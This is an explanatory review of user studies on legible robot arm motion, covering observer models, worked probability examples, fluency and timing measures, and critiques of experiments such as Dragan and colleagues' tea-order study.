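# User studies of legible robot behavior in collaborative tasks

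## What is legible robot behavior, and how is it tested on people?

Legible robot behavior lets a person tell early, and with some confidence, what a robot is about to do. The term comes from human-robot interaction, the branch of robotics that studies robots working near people. It covers both the way a robot moves and added signals such as lights or projected arrows. Engineers have many methods for producing such behavior, but to find out whether it helps anyone, researchers have to put people in front of robots and record what the people do.

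A robot arm is about to fetch one of two cups that stand close together on a counter. A person beside it has to gather the ingredients that go with that cup, but doesn't know which cup it will be. If the hand travels straight to its target, the early part of the reach looks much the same for either cup, so the person waits. If the hand swings out a little towards the outer side of the right-hand cup, the person can start on the right-hand order sooner, though the robot's path is slightly longer. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) built an experiment on this scene in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, using tea orders and color-coded ingredients.

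### Functional, predictable and legible motion

Functional motion reaches the goal without collision but does not account for an observer. Most motion-planning software is designed to produce only functional motion, which is fine for a robot working alone in a cell. Some widely used planners search for a path by random sampling, so the arm may twist or wander on its way to the goal.

Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the robot's goal infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when they already know the goal, which for a reach across a table is usually the direct path.

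Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that legibility and predictability are different properties that often conflict, because they depend on opposite inferences. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when they already know the goal. For example, someone who knows that a colleague wants the right-hand cup can picture how the colleague's hand will travel. Legible motion helps an observer infer the goal from the movement, as when someone sees only a moving hand and has to work out what it is reaching for. Roboticists had often described legibility as a by-product of predictability, reasoning that a robot that moves as people expect should be easy to read.

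*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes predictable and legible motion in terms of probability. A predictable path is the most probable path given the goal, and a legible path is the one that makes the true goal most probable given the path. A path can be both when efficient motion towards one goal would make no sense for any other. For example, if an observer only wants to know which end of a corridor a robot is heading for, they can rule out one end when the robot moves straight towards the other at walking pace. Predictable and legible paths differ in an ambiguous situation, where the direct paths to two or more goals look alike at first, as with the neighboring cups.

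### A model of the observer

To plan a legible path, a robot needs to estimate what an observer will conclude from it. The usual model uses the principle of rational action from psychology, which says that people expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently. An observer with that expectation should doubt any goal for which the robot's motion so far would have been a detour.

For each possible goal, add the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best remaining path to that goal. Then compare the sum with the cost of the best path from the start. The closer the two are, the more probable the goal. Dragan and colleagues used this model in the tea-order experiment, and with the scale written out separately it reads:

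```
P(G | path from S to Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp( −β × [ C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S) ] )
```

S is the start, Q is the hand's current position, and G is a candidate goal. C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost from S to G. P(G) is how probable the goal seemed before the robot moved, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The bracketed term measures the detour, and β sets how strongly a detour counts against a goal.

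Some numbers make this concrete. Put the hand at (0, 0) and the cups at (−10, 50) and (10, 50), all in centimeters. Let cost be path length, set β at 0.5 per centimeter, and treat the cups as equally likely at the outset. (The planner behind the tea-order experiment measured cost by squared velocity instead of length, but length is easier to check by hand.)

On the direct path to the right-hand cup, the hand passes through (4, 20) after traveling 20.4 cm. Going from there to the left-hand cup would take another 33.1 cm, for a total of 53.5 cm, which is 2.5 cm longer than the straight path of 51.0 cm. The hand has made no detour for the right-hand cup, and the model gives that cup about a 78 percent probability of being the target.

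If the path bends so that the hand passes through (8, 20) and then continues straight to the same cup, the detour is 0.6 cm for the right-hand cup and 5.5 cm for the left-hand cup. The probability of the right-hand cup is then about 92 percent, and the path is about 1.2 percent longer than the direct one.

The bent path helps most early in the motion. At a height of 10 cm, the probability of the true goal is 62 percent for the direct path and 72 percent for the bent path. By 40 cm, both are above 99 percent and the hand's destination is obvious. The planners that Dragan and colleagues used therefore search for a path that keeps this probability high on average, giving the most weight to the early moments.

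The scale of 0.5 is illustrative, and the percentages depend heavily on it. At 0.1 per centimeter, the same two paths give 56 and 62 percent, a difference an observer might not notice. Goyal and colleagues use the scale to represent attention. In their version of the model, a person who is texting or carrying something assigns more similar probabilities to the goals, and in the extreme case every goal looks equally probable whatever the robot does. The percentages are therefore predictions about an idealized observer, and experiments are needed to test how closely real people match them.

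The formula also gives too high a probability for some exaggerated paths. If the hand passes through (16, 20), well outside the right-hand cup, the model gives that cup a 99 percent probability, on a path 10 percent longer than the direct one. But the calculation allows for only two goals, and a real person may wonder whether the arm is reaching for something else or is broken. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a legible path could stray from the expected one. In their tests with novices, confidence about the robot's intent fell when the motion went beyond that limit.

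### Watching, acting and supervising

The simplest test of legible motion uses a video. A participant watches a robot arm begin to move, stops the video when they feel sure of its goal, and names the goal. Every participant sees the same motion from the same angle, and recruiting people online is cheap. The researcher records when the participant guessed and whether the guess was right. Both measures are needed because participants can guess sooner by being less careful. Some researchers also ask how confident the participant was.

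In a live version, the participant stands in the room with the robot, so depth, size and noise are real, but the participant's only task is still to guess.

Other experiments give people a job that depends on the robot's. For example, participants gather ingredients for the cup the robot fetches, take an object from its gripper, or walk past it in a hallway. Researchers can then observe both when participants make an inference and how they act on it. People can also supervise the robot while it does the task, correcting it when they notice it going wrong. The natural measure is how soon they correct it and whether they do so before the mistake causes harm. In a related arrangement called shared autonomy, a person steers the robot while it infers their goal and helps them reach it.

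Goyal and colleagues object that much of the evidence on legibility comes from people passively watching a robot. They study people walking past a robot, where the person both observes and acts, and the person and robot adjust to each other. The objection seems right, but video studies are still useful. Legible motion is supposed to help by letting people correctly guess the robot's intent sooner, and video studies can test whether people do guess sooner. They can't show that someone busy with a task will look at the robot in time, or trust the guess enough to act on it.

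In experiments where people act, a robot that responds to the participants shows no two of them the same motion, and a clumsy response can outweigh the effect of the path. Dragan and colleagues fixed the cup positions and fetching order in advance, and made the person's action depend on the robot's but never the reverse. This isolates the effect of the motion rather well, but it also removes the mutual adjustment that matters so much in a hallway. Tasks that involve "acting with the robot" therefore differ considerably in realism.

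### Clocks and questionnaires

Coordination time is the time from the start of the robot's motion until the person shows, by word or action, that they have inferred the right goal. Total task time continues until the work is finished. In the tea-order experiment, coordination time ended when the participant said the color aloud or began reaching for the correct ingredients, whichever came first. For hallways, Goyal and colleagues use a similar measure called conflict-resolution time, which captures how early a walker commits to one passing side.

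Another group of measures concerns fluency, meaning how well the actions of person and robot mesh. These measures come from work on robots that anticipate, which is a different subject from legibility. In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) had people assemble carts in a simulated factory, where the person brought the parts and a virtual robot fetched and applied the tools. The robot prepared for the likely next step with one group and only reacted with the other. Hoffman and Breazeal had no accepted measure of fluency, so they tried three. The groups differed in the time between the human's and the robot's actions and in the time both spent moving at once, but not in how long the human stood idle. Average task efficiency did not differ significantly, but the groups' ratings of the robot's contribution to fluency did. A study that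 measures only completion time may therefore miss differences in fluency that participants notice.

Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, later codified four objective measures. Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023), in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, define them as shares of the total task time:

- Robot idle time is the share during which the robot does nothing.
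- Human idle time is the share during which the person does nothing.
- Concurrent activity is the share during which both are active.
- Functional delay is the share that passes between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's next action.

*MAD-TN* (2019) presents a tool for measuring fluency. It adds concurrent inactivity, when both partners are idle, and resource delay, which concerns the time between a partner being ready to use something and it becoming available.

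These measures depend heavily on the task. Suppose the robot needs 10 seconds to bring a cup and the person needs 8 seconds to gather the ingredients. With an ambiguous path, the person starts after 4 seconds and the order takes 12, with 33 percent human idle time and 50 percent concurrent activity. A legible path lets the person start after 2 seconds, which shortens the order to 10 seconds, reduces human idle time to 20 percent and raises concurrent activity to 80 percent.

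If the robot instead needs 14 seconds, the order takes 14 seconds whichever path the arm follows, because everyone ends up waiting for the cup. In both cases the person is idle for 6 seconds, though at different moments, and the person and robot work at the same time for 8 seconds. Only coordination time reflects that the person understood the robot two seconds earlier. (These figures are invented, but the arm in the tea-order experiment was slower than the people, and concurrent motion provided no extra information.) Gupte and colleagues had a similar problem with handovers. They had programmed fixed delays into the exchange, so the two partners' activity hardly overlapped and concurrent activity had little meaning. A null result on one of these measures may reflect the timing of the task more than the robot's motion.

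Questionnaires record participants' own views. On Hoffman's fluency scale, participants rate how much they agree with eight statements, including that the team worked fluently together and that the robot was uncooperative. Other scales cover trust, safety or how easy the robot was to read. At the end, a researcher may ask which version participants preferred.

There is little evidence that timing measures of fluency agree with questionnaire ratings. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) report in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* that Hoffman showed people videos of a simulated team and found that perceived fluency correlated with human idle time and functional delay, but not with robot idle time or concurrent activity. Surprisingly, viewers perceived more fluency when the human was idle for longer. Hoffman guessed that they may have liked seeing the person rest.

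Weiss and colleagues repeated the exercise with videos of a real robot arm and a real person. About 50 online participants rated each set of three videos, which differed in one aspect of timing. For most statements in most sets, the ratings supported the hypothesis that timing made no difference. The clearest exception was the statement that the team worked fluently together. Agreement with it rose as concurrent activity increased from 28 to 49 percent of the task and the time when both were idle fell slightly. That set also had the largest differences between videos. Human idle time varied only between 73 and 86 percent, so the null results may be partly due to how little the videos differed. The participants also only watched the task, and someone who has to wait may notice a delay that a viewer overlooks.

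The scale itself is weakly validated. HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), an expert-reviewed entry in a catalog of questionnaires, rates it at 46 percent on a checklist for scale development. Its developers reported tests of reliability and validity but no factor analysis, the usual way to check whether a set of statements measures one thing or several. A difference in scores is still evidence that people noticed something, though it is harder to say exactly what.

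### The comparison behind a result

In a within-subjects design each participant experiences every condition, while in a between-subjects design each experiences only one. People differ a great deal in how fast they move and how readily they commit to a guess. A within-subjects design removes much of that variation by comparing each person with themselves, so it needs fewer participants to detect a difference of a given size. It also lets participants say which version they liked best.

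In a within-subjects design, earlier rounds affect later ones because participants get better at the task or work out what the researchers hope to find. Dragan and colleagues gave all three motions to each of their 18 participants, balanced the order, and referred only to three "programs" to avoid drawing attention to the movement. A between-subjects design avoids this carry-over, but it needs more people, and participants who see only one robot have nothing to compare it with.

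The measured benefit of legible motion also depends on the path it is compared with. In the two-cup example, a functional path to the right-hand cup might stray left, through (−6, 20). With the same illustrative scale, the model assigns the right-hand cup a probability of only 13 percent at that point, compared with 78 percent on the direct path and 92 percent on the legible one. The same legible path therefore beats the erratic path by 79 percentage points and the direct path by 14. Most of the larger gap comes from the robot no longer misleading people, which a direct path would also achieve.

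The functional planner in the tea-order experiment was random, so the authors generated a small set of paths for each situation and picked the least legible one. That is a fair way to show what can go wrong when a planner ignores the observer, but it does not represent typical functional motion. Dragan (2015) acknowledges in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that, as a result, the step from predictable to legible motion made a smaller difference than the step from functional to predictable. The smaller difference is the relevant one for anyone deciding whether to add legibility to a robot that already moves directly.

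The layout of the cups can also bias the comparison. If the cups are 30 cm to either side of the center line, the direct path alone gives the right-hand cup a probability of more than 99.9 percent at a height of 20 cm, so legible motion has nothing left to add. A study that uses only ambiguous layouts will find a larger benefit than a robot would provide over a day of mixed reaches, while one that uses only easy layouts may find none. Dragan and colleagues also gave all their paths the same duration, because an arm that reaches its cup sooner reveals its goal sooner.

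## How much sooner can an observer tell what the robot is reaching for?

When people only have to watch a reach and name its target, legible motion helps them answer sooner and more accurately, but the gain was small in the best-known experiment, which Dragan and colleagues published in 2013. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes that experiment in detail, along with a second one on how far a motion can be exaggerated.

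### Stopping the video

Viewers saw a simulated point robot, HERB (a two-armed mobile robot) or a person reach for one of two objects that stood close together. The target was always the object on the right, which was also farther away. Each character made a predictable reach and a legible reach, and the legible one swung out to the right. The researchers tried to make the two reaches differ only in their path. HERB moved its elbow and fingers identically in both videos, with the same timing. The person's head was outside the frame, so viewers couldn't use gaze as a cue. All the videos ran slowly.

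The researchers recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some took a test of predictability, and others took a test of legibility in which each person stopped one video to name the target. The published statistics imply about 247 usable responses in the legibility test, or roughly 41 per video.

A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Legible reaches averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73 (p = .019). Someone guessing at random moments would average 2.5, which implies a maximum score of 10. The score combines speed and accuracy, so the gap can't be converted into seconds. If every viewer had been right, a one-point gap would mean stopping the video sooner by about a tenth of its length. The type of reach explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores (η² = .02).

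Scoring a wrong answer as zero treats the viewer as wrong until the end of the video, though everyone knows the target once the hand arrives. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also estimated the probability of a correct inference at each moment, assuming it starts at one half and rises to one by the end. The estimated probability was higher for the legible reach throughout.

### A dot, a robot and a human hand

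The advantage looked strong for the point robot and for HERB, and weaker for the person. Viewers of the human reach were usually right, but they took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations about human movement that even a slightly odd reach makes them hesitate. This is plausible, but the differences between the characters were not statistically significant, so the weaker result for the person may be due to chance.

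The predictability test produced a clearer difference. Participants imagined and drew the path they expected, watched a video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the two matched. The predictable reach scored 0.8 points higher on average. It matched expectations better for the point robot and, according to the paper, for the person, although the printed p-value for the person is 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint for 0.028. For HERB, the legible reach matched expectations at least as well as the predictable one.

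To find out why, the researchers asked five other novices how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. A third imagined HERB pushing against the other object as a prop. People don't always expect an unfamiliar robot to take the direct path, so a planner based on the assumption that they do may give wrong estimates of both predictability and legibility. The result also weakens the claim that a robot must give up predictability to be legible, since HERB's legible reach was easier to read without seeming any stranger.

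### How far can the motion be exaggerated?

The second experiment used only the point robot. Dragan and Srinivasa capped how far the planner's path could depart from the expected one, as measured by the path's cost. They doubled the cap from 10 up to 320 to produce six increasingly exaggerated paths, and added the predictable path as a seventh. Each participant saw one path in a 28-second video and stopped it as before. The analysis covers 297 responses.

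Exaggeration helped a great deal at first. Every path with a ceiling of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the predictable path, and the average score peaked at a ceiling of 40. The choice of path explained about 20 percent of the variation in scores, ten times the share in the first experiment. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because this experiment tested seven paths for a dot and the first tested two paths for each of three characters. Still, they suggest that the small effect in the first experiment depended partly on which legible path the researchers chose.

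The researchers had expected scores to fall again at the highest ceilings, but the decline was not significant. The test could rule out only a drop of 2.81 points or more from the peak to the most exaggerated path, which is large on a ten-point scale, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. The distribution of scores was more informative, because with the ceiling at 320, most people stopped the video near the start and others waited until the end. Recording only when people stop the video doesn't show what they think in the middle of the motion.

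So the researchers showed 90 more people the first half of a path and asked for the target, their confidence, and how strongly they believed the robot was going for neither object. Confidence counted against participants who guessed wrong. Scored this way, it was higher for the path with a ceiling of 40 than for the predictable path or the most exaggerated one. (The paper gives p = 0.45 for the comparison with the most exaggerated path, but the reported t = 2.43 suggests a misprint for 0.045.) Viewers of the most exaggerated path also believed much more strongly that the robot was going for neither object.

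The evidence that exaggeration can go too far therefore comes from this follow-up, not from how quickly people guessed. When the swing is very wide, some people identify the target almost at once, while others wonder whether they have understood the scene. The best ceiling, 40, is specific to this layout because the cost depends on distances and speeds. Dragan and Srinivasa list how to choose a ceiling for a new situation as an unsolved problem.

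### Do the formulas agree with people?

How legible a planned path is depends on how well the planner's formula predicts what people will infer. Researchers usually test a new formula by showing people the path it favors and a path from a rival method. Comparing ten formulas this way would take 45 pairwise experiments, each typically covering a single reach.

Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, instead designed a set of paths by hand, measured how well people could read them, and checked whether ten formulas from six papers gave matching scores. They filmed a robot arm making eight different reaches towards one of three objects. Of 640 online participants, about 80 saw each reach. They watched the first 25 percent of the motion, then 50, 75 and 100 percent, and guessed the target each time.

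People generally guessed better as they saw more of the motion, but some reaches misled them. One was meant to be confusing, and most viewers misread it at first. The researchers had designed two others after discussions with colleagues, and one was among the easiest to read, but viewers initially misread the other. Even specialists, it seems, can't reliably tell by looking at a path whether it will be legible.

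The formulas agreed only moderately with people. Wallkotter and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Most values were around 0.5 in magnitude. The formula with the highest correlation, by Busch and colleagues, uses human guesses as an input, so its success is little evidence that a formula can replace them. Among the rest, Wallkotter and colleagues recommend one by Bodden and colleagues that infers the target from the hand's velocity. *Evaluating Intent-Expressive Robot Arm Motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper from the same group, examined the trade-offs between arm movements designed for people to watch. The formula of Dragan and colleagues did about as well as most others on the filmed reaches.

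The formulas written for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, correlated negatively with human accuracy. Wallkotter and colleagues trace this to a penalty on path length. A clip that shows more of the reach contains a longer path, so the penalty lowered its score even as people's guesses improved. A formula could also correlate positively with human accuracy just because its score rises as more of the path becomes visible, even if it couldn't tell a clear reach from a confusing one. Wallkotter and colleagues also used each formula's published settings without tuning them. The ranking is therefore less informative than the finding that no formula came close to replacing human viewers.

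### Where the observer stands

A path that is legible from one position can be ambiguous from another. A sideways swing of the robot's hand is obvious to someone facing the robot, but to someone at the side, looking along the direction of the swing, the hand mostly seems to come closer or move away.

In a second study, Wallkotter and colleagues showed 102 people the first half of two simulated reaches, each toward one of four cubes. Each person saw both reaches from one of three angles. The share of correct guesses for the same reach varied with the angle, but eight of the ten formulas gave it the same score from every angle.

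Nikolaidis and colleagues (2016) had proposed a remedy, described in *SLOT-V* (2022), in which the planner projects the path and the possible targets onto the plane that the observer sees, then applies the formula of Dragan and colleagues to the projection. It can also account for objects that block the observer's view. On the filmed reaches, this version agreed with people better than the original did. In the simulated study, the original formula wrongly favored the straighter reach. The version with a viewpoint kept some of that error and did worse than the other formulas that had positive correlations. But two reaches from three angles give only six data points, so the study is better evidence that viewpoint matters than of which formula handles it best.

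Legible motion is harder to plan for several observers, because a bend that helps one person may be invisible to another. According to *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021) optimized the motion for a whole group instead of one person and tested it with simulated videos. *Legibot* (2024) addressed a similar problem for a mobile service robot. Its 132 online participants watched videos from the positions of two people, one of whom the robot was approaching. In one scenario both people faced the robot at equal distances, and in the other the robot came from the side and their distances differed. The hypothesis was that the legible planner would produce more correct guesses in at least one of the partial videos. This standard is lenient because each extra video adds another chance of finding a difference. A person who sits in a poor position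 needs to understand the robot throughout the approach, and an average over viewers can hide the fact that this person does not.

### More objects and more clutter

Most experiments in which people watch the robot use two objects placed close together, a layout that favors legible motion. According to the observer model, smaller scenes also need more exaggeration. In the two-cup example from the previous section, the probability that the hand was reaching for the right-hand cup was 78 percent when it had covered 40 percent of the direct path. If every distance is halved, the probability at that point is 65 percent, because going to the other cup would now involve a smaller detour.

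Adding a third object can remove the benefit entirely. With another cup midway between the two, at (0, 50), and the same illustrative scale, a direct reach for the middle cup gives it only a 41 percent probability at a height of 20 cm. Bending the path to the right, through (4, 20), lowers this to 36 percent because it makes the right-hand cup look more likely. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise say that the most legible path to a goal in the middle is the predictable one. Bending the path still helps for the outer cups. For the right-hand cup, the bent path through (8, 20) raises the probability from 50 to 69 percent, although it would have reached 92 percent with only two cups.

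Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues had 40 people watch real Baxter robots, which have two arms and a humanoid upper body, reach for objects in a row of five or in a cluttered group of 20. The robot paused partway, and participants ranked the five objects they thought were its most likely targets. Everyone saw two planners designed for legibility. One, based on the work of Bodden and colleagues, keeps the hand high until it is over the target and then lowers it. The other, designed by Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues, steers the hand away from other objects as if they repelled it.

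People's first guesses were significantly farther from the right object with 20 objects in the scene than with five, whichever planner was used (p < .0001). The two planners performed about equally well with five objects. With 20, the proposed planner did better, clearly in the first part of the reach (p < .0001) and less so in the second (p < .05). Planners that perform equally well in a simple scene may therefore differ in a cluttered one.

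The authors also say they have conclusively shown that solutions from simple scenes do not extend to cluttered ones. This seems too strong, because the number of objects and their crowding changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also didn't include a plain direct motion for comparison, so it can't show whether either planner was better than simply reaching for the object. Many participants said they would have preferred smoother or straighter movements. Many also found the sudden stops, which were part of the test, confusing.

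### Motion from generative models

Newer planners learn legible motion from examples. Many use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a path step by step. In *Legibility Diffuser*, Bronars, Cheng and Xu trained such a model on human demonstrations that reached the same object in different ways. As the model generates a path, their method pushes it away from paths that lead to another object.

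The researchers scored each reach by how far the hand stayed from the other object, with extra weight on the early part of the reach. On a scale where the lowest-scoring demonstration gets 0 and the highest gets 1, their method averaged 1.14 in simulation, compared with 0.77 for the same model without the push. On a real arm, the scores were 0.68 and 0.42. The researchers did not ask anyone to guess the target and left a user study to future work.

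The exaggeration experiment gives a reason to be careful with these numbers. As the hand swings wider, a score that rewards distance from the wrong object keeps rising, but viewers stop benefiting and eventually suspect that the robot is reaching for neither object. A motion that scores higher than the best demonstration could therefore be clearer or too exaggerated, and only testing it with viewers can show which.

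Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, try to exaggerate the robot's motion only in scenes that need it. Their system draws an ellipse over the region between the robot and its target. If another object lies inside, the system generates a legible path, and otherwise an efficient one. In a simulated reaching task, they compared its path efficiency with that of an ordinary diffusion model and their own reproduction of Legibility Diffuser. Higher scores mean shorter paths. In ambiguous scenes, the new system scored 0.43, Legibility Diffuser 0.13, and the ordinary diffusion model 0.67. In clear scenes, the new system was the most efficient of the three, at 0.80.

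This sensibly applies the finding that legible motion helps mainly in ambiguous scenes. But the ellipse is a geometric guess about what confuses people, and the authors have not yet tested it on them. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a planner with smoothly adjustable legibility, again only in simulated reaching. Such a planner would make it easy to repeat the exaggeration experiment with a realistic arm instead of a dot.

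### From guessing to working together

Experiments in which people watch a robot are designed to reveal small differences in how they infer its goal, partly by using slow videos. A tenth of the motion lasts 2.8 seconds in a 28-second video but only 0.2 seconds in a two-second reach, roughly the time a person needs to react to a simple signal. Even if the proportional gain were the same at normal speed, a coworker might have no time to use it, though slower robots leave more time.

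A legible motion also takes longer, unless the robot speeds up to compensate. Suppose a person recognizes the target 0.2 seconds sooner but the arm arrives 0.3 seconds later. They gain 0.2 seconds if they can start their own part of the job once they recognize the target, but lose 0.3 seconds if they have to wait for the object. Recognition comes equally early in both cases, so measuring it isn't enough to tell whether the team got faster.

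In the online tests, a wrong guess affected only a score the viewer never saw, but a coworker who acts on a wrong guess may have to put down the wrong parts or may find their hand in the robot's way. The coworker may reasonably wait until they are nearly certain, and by then the direct path may be just as clear as the legible one.

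## Does a legible robot arm make shared work faster and smoother?

People who work beside a robot arm recognize its goal sooner when it moves legibly, but there is much less evidence that they finish the work sooner. For a legible path to save time, the person has to infer the goal earlier, act on that inference earlier, and then not lose the gain before the job is done. In the tea-order task, the times add up like this:

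```
person finishes = coordination time + action time
order is ready  = when the slower of the two, person or robot, finishes
```

Action time is how long the person takes to gather the ingredients. Legible motion should shorten coordination time, but the person saves no time overall if action time grows by the same amount.

### Four tea orders

Dragan and colleagues recruited 18 people aged 18 to 61 from the local community, only five of whom had a technical background. Each participant worked with a two-armed mobile robot to fill four orders in a row. The robot fetched one of four colored cups, the participant collected ingredients from the bins of that color, and both put their items on a tray.

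Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back. They therefore had to infer its goal only for the first and third orders, because only one cup was left in the row for the second and fourth. In the first order the cups stood far apart, so even a direct reach revealed the target early. In the third they stood closer together and farther from the robot, which made the target ambiguous. The third order was therefore the main test, and since participants had already watched the robot fill two orders, surprise at a moving arm should have mattered little.

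The robot moved predictably in a practice round, which made it less novel but also taught participants to expect direct reaches. Each participant then did the whole task three times, once each with functional, predictable and legible motion. All the paths took the same amount of time, and the functional path was the least legible of a small set. The robot took the cups in the same order in all three test rounds. One participant noticed this and hardly needed to watch the arm in his last round, which used functional motion.

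### What happened to the time saved

In the ambiguous order, coordination time was 33 percent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were quicker with the legible path. In the unambiguous order, coordination time did not differ between the two motions, as the observer model predicts.

This is stronger evidence than a stopped-video study provides, since the participants were doing a task with a real arm. But they could end the timing by naming the color and then hesitate before reaching. The result therefore supports earlier inference more directly than earlier action.

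Total task time, measured until the last ingredient touched the tray, was lower on average with legible than with predictable motion, but the difference was not significant (p = .27). This is a surprisingly high p-value given that 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion. Participants took slightly longer to gather the ingredients in the legible condition. In the video recordings, Dragan and colleagues saw that some people picked the right cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check their guess.

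A gain is also statistically harder to detect in the total time. In an invented example, someone needs 3 seconds to infer the goal and 7 to gather the ingredients. Cutting the inference time by a third saves 1 second, or 10 percent of the total, and a glance back that takes 0.4 seconds reduces the saving to 6 percent. The total also includes differences in how fast people gather things, which obscure the effect. With 18 participants, the study could easily miss a small gain in total time, so its null result is weak evidence that there was none.

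Even a clear gain in this measure would not have meant the tea was ready sooner, because the order was not complete until the slower arm finished. Legible motion could at most have given the person some spare time at the end. That would be useful if they had another task to do, but the experiment did not include one.

Coordination time and total task time were both significantly longer with functional motion than with predictable motion (p < .0001 for each). Participants worked alongside the erratic arm, although the researchers had expected them to wait until it stopped. Their main complaint was that it was hard to coordinate with. Some leaned back or carried their ingredients to the tray along a curve. Some hurried to make up for their late start, and one called out "Wait for me!" Others slowed down because they kept stopping to watch.

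Dragan writes in the introduction to her thesis that the results suggest a more efficient team. For total task time, only the comparison with functional motion supports this. If a robot already reaches directly, exaggerating its motion has not been shown to shorten the task.

### Ratings and preferences

Participants rated functional motion significantly lower than predictable and legible motion on every questionnaire scale. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, but none of those differences was significant. The largest difference was in fluency, and there was no difference in safety.

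At the end, however, participants had to choose which program they had been fastest with, which was easiest and which they preferred. Legible motion scored significantly higher than predictable motion on the three questions combined (p < .01), and 12 of the 18 participants preferred it. The rating scales may have had too little room to show this difference, which a forced choice can reveal even when both ratings are high. When asked whether it was easy to predict what the robot was reaching for, participants gave predictable motion an average of 6 out of 7 and legible motion 6.61.

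Participants found the goal easier to read, but they gave the robot little credit for helping them. Their average rating of whether it could reason about making its goal easier to predict was 5.11 for predictable motion and 5.27 for legible motion. A few noticed that the arm moved in a way that conveyed its target, and one compared the start of the legible reach to pointing.

Less extroverted participants were more likely to prefer legible motion (r = −.49, p = .04), but extroversion was not related to whether legible motion shortened their coordination time. The study had 18 participants and used a questionnaire covering five personality traits, so one correlation of this size could well be due to chance. Dragan and colleagues ask for more research before anyone relies on it.

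Some participants read intentions into the functional path. They thought the robot was looking for a cup, was playing with them, or had tricked them. One person preferred this program overall, and a couple rated it the most intelligent of the three, so people can apparently consider a robot intelligent without being able to tell what it is about to do.

### Did people expect the legible path?

Participants tended to rate legible motion as more predictable than the direct path, even though it departs from that path. Some described legible motion as natural or efficient, while some criticized the direct path as inefficient or wrongly claimed that it had first headed for the other cup. Scores on the predictability and legibility scales were closely correlated (r = .91). Dragan and colleagues call this rationalization, meaning that participants came to believe they would have expected the motion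 that made their job easier.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it pools all three motions and functional motion scored low on both scales. That alone would produce a high correlation, even if participants had clearly distinguished legible from predictable motion. The comments and legible motion's higher predictability ratings are more persuasive.

To test the explanation, the researchers ran an online follow-up with 16 people who had no goal to infer. They watched a motion from the practice round, thought about how the robot would move in the ambiguous order, and then saw both reaches and chose the one that better matched their expectation. About 70 percent of the choices went to the predictable reach (p = .0251), the reverse of the earlier ratings. (That p-value fits a one-sided test on 22 of 32 choices, so each person probably chose twice.)

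Dragan and colleagues attribute the rationalization solely to the need to coordinate. The follow-up is consistent with that, but it also differed in other ways. Its participants were different people who watched videos, made a choice instead of giving a rating, and had just seen an example of the robot reaching directly. The online viewers of HERB also had no job to do, but they had seen no such example, and they found the legible reach at least as expected as the direct one. People's expectations may depend as much on what they have seen the robot do as on whether they need to infer its goal.

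Predictability ratings collected after a joint task seem to reflect how easy the task felt, so they are a poor measure of whether people could have anticipated the robot's motion.

### Acting together instead of acting sooner

The tea-order participants had some reason to start early, but many people didn't try to be quick in a pouring task studied in *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2018).

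A robot and a person each picked up a cup and emptied it into the same bin. The person chose a cup first, from the left or right, and the robot took one from the other side. The robot then chose one of two bins at random, and the person had to tell from its arm's motion which bin to use. In two of the four conditions, the robot recognized which cup the person wanted by tracking a blue glove. In the other two, it waited until the person had removed a cup from the table. The researchers tested each version once with predictable motion and once with legible motion, and 18 university students completed all four conditions.

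The main timing measure ended when the person began to move their cup towards the bin, so it measured action and not just a spoken guess. Legible motion made this happen only marginally sooner (p < .09). The time from then until the person started to pour did not differ significantly.

Chang and colleagues noticed that many participants tried to pour at the same moment as the robot, probably to cooperate with it. Someone waiting to pour with the robot gains little from knowing the right bin two seconds earlier, so inferring the goal sooner may not make them act sooner, even when they are certain of it.

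The participants still preferred legible motion. With it, they rated the team as more fluent, and the robot as more capable and as contributing more. Fourteen of the 18 thought that one of the four programs had performed significantly better and, judging from the percentages, 11 of those 14 picked one with legible motion.

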